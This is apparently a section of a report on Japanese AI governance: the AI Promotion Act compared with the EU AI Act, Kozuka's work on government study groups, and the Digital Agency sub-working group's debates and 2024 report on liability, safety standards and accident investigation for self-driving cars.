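### The AI Promotion Act and the EU AI Act

According to the ECGI post, the EU and Japan agreed on human-centred principles but then took different approaches. The EU was working on a binding regulation, while Japan was helping companies put voluntary principles into practice. The EU has since adopted its AI Act, which Global Relay's *How global companies can contend with Japan and EU AI guidance* calls the world's first comprehensive law on AI.

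Japan now also has a statute, the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to a newsletter by One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 really addresses companies. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, explains that the government can request information from businesses, analyse cases of misuse and issue guidance. More detailed advice for companies is in separate, non-binding guidelines, which developed partly from the 2017 draft.

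Kozuka's 2018 observation that Japan preferred not to create a new legal framework for AI is therefore out of date. The contrast Kozuka drew with Europe in 2020 remains more accurate, since Japan's Act promotes a policy while the EU's imposes binding duties.

Yoshinaga thinks the Japanese approach works because companies fear for their reputation and know that stricter rules may follow if they ignore the guidelines. This is close to what Kozuka means by state-induced self-regulation. Yoshinaga also stresses that Japan amends binding laws for particular sectors, such as the traffic law that now allows some highly automated driving.

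Others wanted more from legislation. In an article on whether AI principles work, Fumio Shimpo of Keio University had proposed putting the principles into a basic law or requiring companies by law to publish information about them. The Act may also change, as the government's AI plan of July 2026 calls for continual review of the system, according to One Asia Lawyers Group.

CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* distinguishes between the social risks of present AI and the risks of artificial general intelligence. The dangers Kozuka discusses in the 2018 article and the ECGI post, such as accidents, bias and loss of privacy, are mostly of the first kind. Controllability, one of the nine principles from 2017, may matter for both, and Yoshinaga suggests that Japan might revive it as AI systems become more autonomous.

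## What has Kozuka done on Japanese government study groups?

Expert groups convened by ministries write much of Japan's soft law on AI, including the 2017 draft guidelines. Kozuka has written about how such groups work, sat on one and chaired three others.

### Councils and study groups

Kozuka's 2018 article contrasts Japanese government study groups (*kenkyūkai*) with advisory councils (*shingikai*). An advisory council has a basis in statute and answers questions that a minister refers to it. Ministries also customarily ask these councils to examine amendments to important laws. A study group needs no statute, and a senior official or the head of a single division can set one up, usually to discuss one topic intensively.

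The communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, which wrote the 2017 guidelines, was even less formal, because the ministry's policy research institute ran its meetings. Kozuka thought this might explain why the guidelines started from a vision of a future society and were more than a compromise between interested parties. The Conference could also discuss medical AI and self-driving cars, which other ministries oversee. Those ministries had their own groups, which led to conflicts. Lawyers joined this work late. The first of the Conference's predecessors, in 2015, had twelve members and no lawyers.

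Officials usually act as a group's secretariat and draft its report, while the chair runs the discussion. The Digital Agency's minutes, *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第6回)議事録* (2024), show Kozuka chairing the last meeting of a group on self-driving cars. Kozuka decided who spoke next, asked a car industry representative to clarify a point, and separated the members' comments that had general support from those that did not. The members then left the final wording to Kozuka and the secretariat.

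A chair can therefore influence a report, but the report's conclusions are still the group's. Before offering one personal opinion at that meeting, Kozuka said he was speaking as a member, not as the chair.

### Kozuka's roles

| Body | Role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Conference toward AI Network Society (communications ministry) | Member | Joining date unclear |
| Study group on uses of the metaverse (communications ministry) | Chair | From August 2022 |
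| Study group on a safe and secure metaverse (communications ministry) | Chair | From autumn 2023 |
| Sub-working group on self-driving cars (Digital Agency) | Chair | December 2023 to May 2024 |
| Consumer Safety Investigation Commission | Member | Serving in May 2024 |

In the 2018 article, Kozuka describes the Conference from the outside and does not mention being a member. He may have joined before or after writing it, so it is unclear whether he wrote it as a member.

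"Metaverse" is a loose name for shared virtual worlds that people enter through avatars. In 2023, the first metaverse group reported on the problems these worlds raise for users and businesses, and called for a common international understanding of them. In 2024, the second group produced non-binding principles for companies that provide virtual worlds.

### Who answers for a driverless car?

In November 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told ministries to speed up work on rules for self-driving cars. The sub-working group followed on 25 December. According to a transport ministry overview, it had an outside expert as chair and belonged to a working group on mobility chaired by an adviser to the prime minister.

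Twelve of the 16 members, including Kozuka, were lawyers. The other four were two engineering academics and one representative each from the car makers' and insurers' associations. The lawyers included Gen Goto, who co-wrote work on company boards with Kozuka, and Tomotaka Fujita, who convened the first private group on maritime law reform.

Japanese traffic law mostly places duties on drivers and enforces them with criminal penalties. A fully self-driving car has no driver to carry those duties. According to the secretariat's notes for the sixth meeting, the law could instead place them on the car's user, whose car might fail its inspection after a breach, or on the manufacturer, with criminal penalties added.

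The sub-working group's final report (2024) deals with accidents that happen while the system is properly in control. It covers cars that drive themselves under set conditions (Level 4) or everywhere (Level 5). It also covers Level 3 cars, which may ask a human to take over, if the human has not yet had time to respond.

If such a car injures someone, *operator's liability* applies. The operator is whoever runs the car for their own benefit, such as its owner or a bus company. Operators escape liability only by proving that they and any driver took care, that the victim or another outsider was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. This is so difficult that the liability is strict in practice. The operator's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it may have to prove a defect in complicated software without having the data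 it needs.

This rule does not cover property damage. In October 2023, a self-driving vehicle in the town of Eiheiji touched a parked bicycle. If it had injured a rider, the rider could have claimed compensation without proving anyone's fault, but a claim for the bicycle alone would have required proof of negligence or a defect.

Criminal law is less certain. The usual offence of negligent driving generally requires a driver. Without one, prosecutors could consider charging the owner, or people who work for the manufacturer or transport company, with the broader offence of professional negligence. Engineers could then face prosecution without having known in advance how safe their system had to be.

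### Three ways to share the cost

Goto opened the fourth meeting, on 29 March 2024, with a presentation on civil liability, as the Digital Agency's minutes of that meeting show. The Digital Agency's *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a secretariat paper for the fifth meeting, summarises the discussion as a choice between three systems:

- Abolish operator's liability or make it depend on fault, and make the manufacturer carry the burden of proof about defects.
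- Excuse both operator and manufacturer if the car met a set standard, and pay victims from a public fund financed by manufacturers.
- Keep operator's liability, but make sure that insurers can really recover money from manufacturers when the car caused the accident.

The first would give manufacturers the strongest reason to invest in safety. The second depends on the regulator, since a lax standard would not keep people safe and a very strict one would delay the cars. The third leaves victims in the same position as now, and its effect on manufacturers depends on how often insurers recover the money.

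The final report left the existing system in place. It called for operator's liability to be reexamined before the arrival of robotaxis, which the government expected in early 2026, and left the idea of a fund for later study. Harada, a professor of administrative law at Kyoto University who had proposed a version of the fund, told the last meeting that such a fund was probably impossible, though he still thought nothing less would solve the underlying problem.

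### What the report proposed

The existing safety standard requires that a self-driving system should not endanger other traffic. A manufacturer cannot tell from this which precautions are enough. The report proposed to describe the requirements in more specific words first and to put numbers on them later, using court decisions, traffic statistics and the state of the technology. It based them on four principles:

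1. The car obeys traffic law.
2. It causes no accident as long as other road users obey the law too.
3. It avoids accidents as far as possible even when others break the law.
4. If an accident is unavoidable, it limits the harm as far as possible.

The report then proposed that meeting the standards should count in the manufacturer's favour after an accident. Regulators would not penalise the manufacturer for a defect. Prosecutors would take compliance into account if the standards were sound. In a civil case, a court would be more likely to find no defect and no negligence in the car's design.

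None of this makes the manufacturer immune from liability. A court could still find that it should have prevented the accident, for instance because the technology had advanced or because the rest of the industry did more than the standards required. The report adds that the state might be at fault if it had failed to update the standards.

The report credits a chart in the criminal law analysis to papers by Kozuka and by Hatano, the car makers' representative. Under the chart, the manufacturer may be criminally liable if it could specifically have foreseen the accident and the car could have avoided it. The manufacturer is not liable if the accident was not specifically foreseeable, or if it was foreseeable but unavoidable, though in the latter case the car should still reduce the harm. A version of the chart from the fourth meeting extends the scheme to civil liability based on fault, with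 the caveat that courts may judge foreseeability differently there.

Foreseeability is a weaker limit for software than for people. A human driver has a second or two to notice a child behind a parked van, and a court judges what that driver could have foreseen in that moment. Programmers have months to imagine such situations, so they can foresee far more of them. The report acknowledges this difficulty, which is one reason it calls for the standards to spell out particular types of accident.

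Some members were concerned that if meeting the standard is usually enough to avoid liability, manufacturers have little incentive to make their cars safer than it requires. The report mentions better recovery by insurers and regular updates to the standards as possible remedies.

However, giving compliance the proposed weight would make it harder for insurers to recover money from manufacturers. If a car meets every standard but still injures a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, the operator's insurer must normally pay. It will then struggle to recover the money from the manufacturer if a court considers the car free of defects. The victim is still protected in such a case, and operators pay for that protection through their premiums.

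The minutes of the fifth meeting, held on 26 April 2024, list a guest from a group of bereaved families of traffic victims. The families supported self-driving cars and accepted that accidents would not disappear entirely. They opposed any criminal immunity for accidents that would otherwise lead to punishment, such as those caused by a car breaking traffic law, according to a Digital Agency summary of August 2024.

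### An independent investigator

A committee at a traffic research foundation already investigates accidents involving self-driving cars, but it cannot compel anyone to help. It had completed one investigation by the time of the report, and some of those involved, including victims, had not given it their accounts. The report proposed that manufacturers whose systems are approved should, as a result, have to cooperate after serious accidents. In the longer term, it recommended an independent body like the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates aircraft, train and ship accidents. Such a body looks for causes and leaves blame to the police and the courts.

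Members disagreed about how much power the investigator should have. Takahashi, a practising lawyer, favoured some compulsory powers but worried that strong ones would discourage manufacturers from developing the technology. Imai, a criminal law professor, thought people might reveal more if they spoke voluntarily.

Kozuka spoke here as an ordinary member. The Consumer Safety Investigation Commission, on which he sat, had held compulsory powers for ten years without using them, and had gathered all its information voluntarily. Kozuka suggested that a body could strike a balance in how it used its powers. The example shows that an investigator can manage without compulsion, but companies may have cooperated because they knew the Commission could compel them.

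### A right turn across traffic

Takahashi's best example of a vague rule concerned right turns. Cars in Japan drive on the left, so a car turning right has to cross the oncoming lane. Traffic law describes the correct path for the turn, but Takahashi said at the last meeting that criminal cases depend on how much speeding the turning driver should have expected from the oncoming car, and rarely on the path.

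Suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h and the turning car needs five seconds to clear the lane. The gap it needs depends on the speed it assumes:

| Assumed speed of the oncoming car | Distance covered in five seconds |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h (the limit) | 83 metres |
| 70 km/h | 97 metres |
| 90 km/h | 125 metres |
| 100 km/h | 139 metres |

If the oncoming car is 110 metres away, a program that allows for 10 km/h of speeding will turn. At 90 km/h, the oncoming car would arrive in 4.4 seconds, before the turning car had cleared the oncoming lane. A program that allows for 40 km/h of speeding will wait. Sensors can measure the oncoming car's speed, but its driver may accelerate afterwards. Takahashi pointed out that drivers do this when the light turns yellow.

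According to Takahashi, a driver must certainly expect others to exceed the speed limit by 10 to 20 km/h, but courts are divided about 30 to 40. One Tokyo High Court decision did not require the driver to expect even 20, but that case involved a moped riding along the strip at the edge of the road, where the driver had no reason to expect it. Takahashi thought that most decisions supported at least 30 km/h and proposed writing a uniform 40 into the law, possibly with a set distance from the junction.

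The number would affect liability as well as safety. If the standard required manufacturers to expect other cars to exceed the limit by up to 40 km/h, a crash with a car going 30 km/h over would look foreseeable and avoidable, and the manufacturer might be liable. If the figure were 20 km/h, the manufacturer could argue that its car had done what the rules required. A higher figure would also make the car wait for longer gaps, which might hold up the traffic behind it.

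Imai objected that designing for other people's speeding fits badly with a principle that self-driving cars obey the law. He feared that such a car might itself speed through the junction. Takahashi replied that the problem arises only while human drivers share the road, since fully automated traffic would keep to the limit. A car can be designed to allow for other drivers' speeding without speeding itself, so the two ideas are compatible, although Imai was right that a bad habit does not become lawful by being common. Hatano worried instead that strict new rules for machines could create a double standard that human drivers would be unable to follow.

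Kozuka responded that nobody could assume a world of fully automated traffic from the start. He said police and courts had so far dealt with lawbreakers through practical judgment, and it was still unclear how to hand that judgment to a machine. He then moved the meeting on because the subject was too large for the time left. The final report did not choose a number either. A footnote records the range of past decisions (10 to 40 km/h), the suggestion of a uniform rule and the concern about human drivers.

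### Who has to prove what?

Takahashi also objected to how the draft report described victims' claims. It stated that people who sue under the Civil Code's general negligence rule must prove that the car's failure to meet the standards caused their loss. It made an exception for claims based on operator's liability, but Takahashi thought it still gave the wrong impression of how injury cases work.

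When an employee injures someone with a company car, the victim typically sues both the employee and the company. The company faces operator's liability, while the employee is liable under the general rule, under which the victim in principle must prove negligence. Takahashi told the group that in practice courts treat the two claims alike and do not require that proof. He defended this as a form of solidarity, since almost anyone can be hurt in a car accident and most drivers could cause one, so everyone pays into insurance and injured people get money without a long argument about proof.

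He was particularly concerned about a passage calling for a review of operator's liability for privately owned Level 5 cars. He could accept a review of who counts as the operator, but he strongly opposed any review that might return the burden of proof to victims, because people would then be afraid to walk outside and would lose trust in the technology.

Kozuka replied that the transport ministry's 2018 report had kept operator's liability "for the time being" for cars up to Level 4. He therefore understood the draft's wording as neutral, meaning only that the question needed further study, and took Takahashi's comment as a view on where that study should go. His reading was accurate, but it gave Takahashi no assurance, since a neutral study could still lead to the result he feared.

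The final report left the passage on Level 5 open. It kept the sentence about proof but added a footnote on the court practice Takahashi had described. The main text records a proposal to go further and reverse the burden of proof by law, so that the other side would have to disprove both the breach of the standards and its link to the harm.

### How Kozuka closed the discussion

In summing up as chair, Kozuka asked for the report to put more emphasis on three points: that accident investigation is separate from blame, that someone must be responsible for updating cars when the standards change, and that turning traffic rules into a form machines can follow is an important task. The final version has footnotes on all three.

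Kozuka also named matters on which the group had not agreed, including the investigator's compulsory powers and deferred prosecution, an American practice in which a company avoids trial by agreeing to reform. Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, had recommended deferred prosecution as a way to make companies cooperate, while Yoshikai, another law professor, doubted that it prevented repeat offences. Kozuka said that the group could not take a position on this in the report. He suggested leaving issues in the minutes if they were too large or might cause trouble later.

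In closing, Kozuka thanked the members and asked the officials to make the purpose of the work clear to the public. Kozuka said the group had gone to this trouble because it wanted self-driving technology to reduce traffic accidents in Japan, even if only slightly. Kozuka had also told the members that some follow-up was necessary.

### What the ministries did next

The Digital Agency divided the follow-up into 13 tasks. The transport ministry had a part in ten of them and set up its own working group, which met from October 2024 to May 2025. Three members of Kozuka's group joined it, but Kozuka is not on its member list. The ministry group's interim report (2025) took up all three main proposals.

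On safety, it adopted the four principles almost word for word. It chose to revise a guideline first, rather than the binding standard, to leave manufacturers some freedom in designing their cars. Examiners would test a car in a range of dangerous situations, in simulations and on test tracks, and compare it with a "competent and careful human driver". The ministry still had to define that driver more precisely, and the right turn shows how hard this may be.

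The group planned for the existing Japan Transport Safety Board to investigate accidents in which a car at Level 3 or above was driving itself and someone was, or could have been, killed or seriously injured. The Board could also investigate serious incidents, such as a self-driving car running a red light. The group noted that the Board would need more staff, money and technical equipment.

The group also clarified operator's liability for robotaxis. A taxi company that hires a technology firm to run its driverless cars remains the operator, and the technology firm normally does not become one. Passengers are never operators. If the technology firm carelessly fails to update the software, the taxi company cannot argue that it took proper care itself. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim against the taxi company without working out which business made the mistake. This preserves the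 protection that Takahashi wanted for Level 4 taxis, but the group left Level 5 for later.

The economy ministry's 2026 guidance on civil liability for AI came from a separate study group, which did not list Kozuka as a member.

Robotaxis were beginning to enter service in Japan by 2026. The International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences, a Japanese research body, published *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* (2026) because it considered it still unclear how safe a self-driving car must be at a minimum and how to divide responsibility after an accident.
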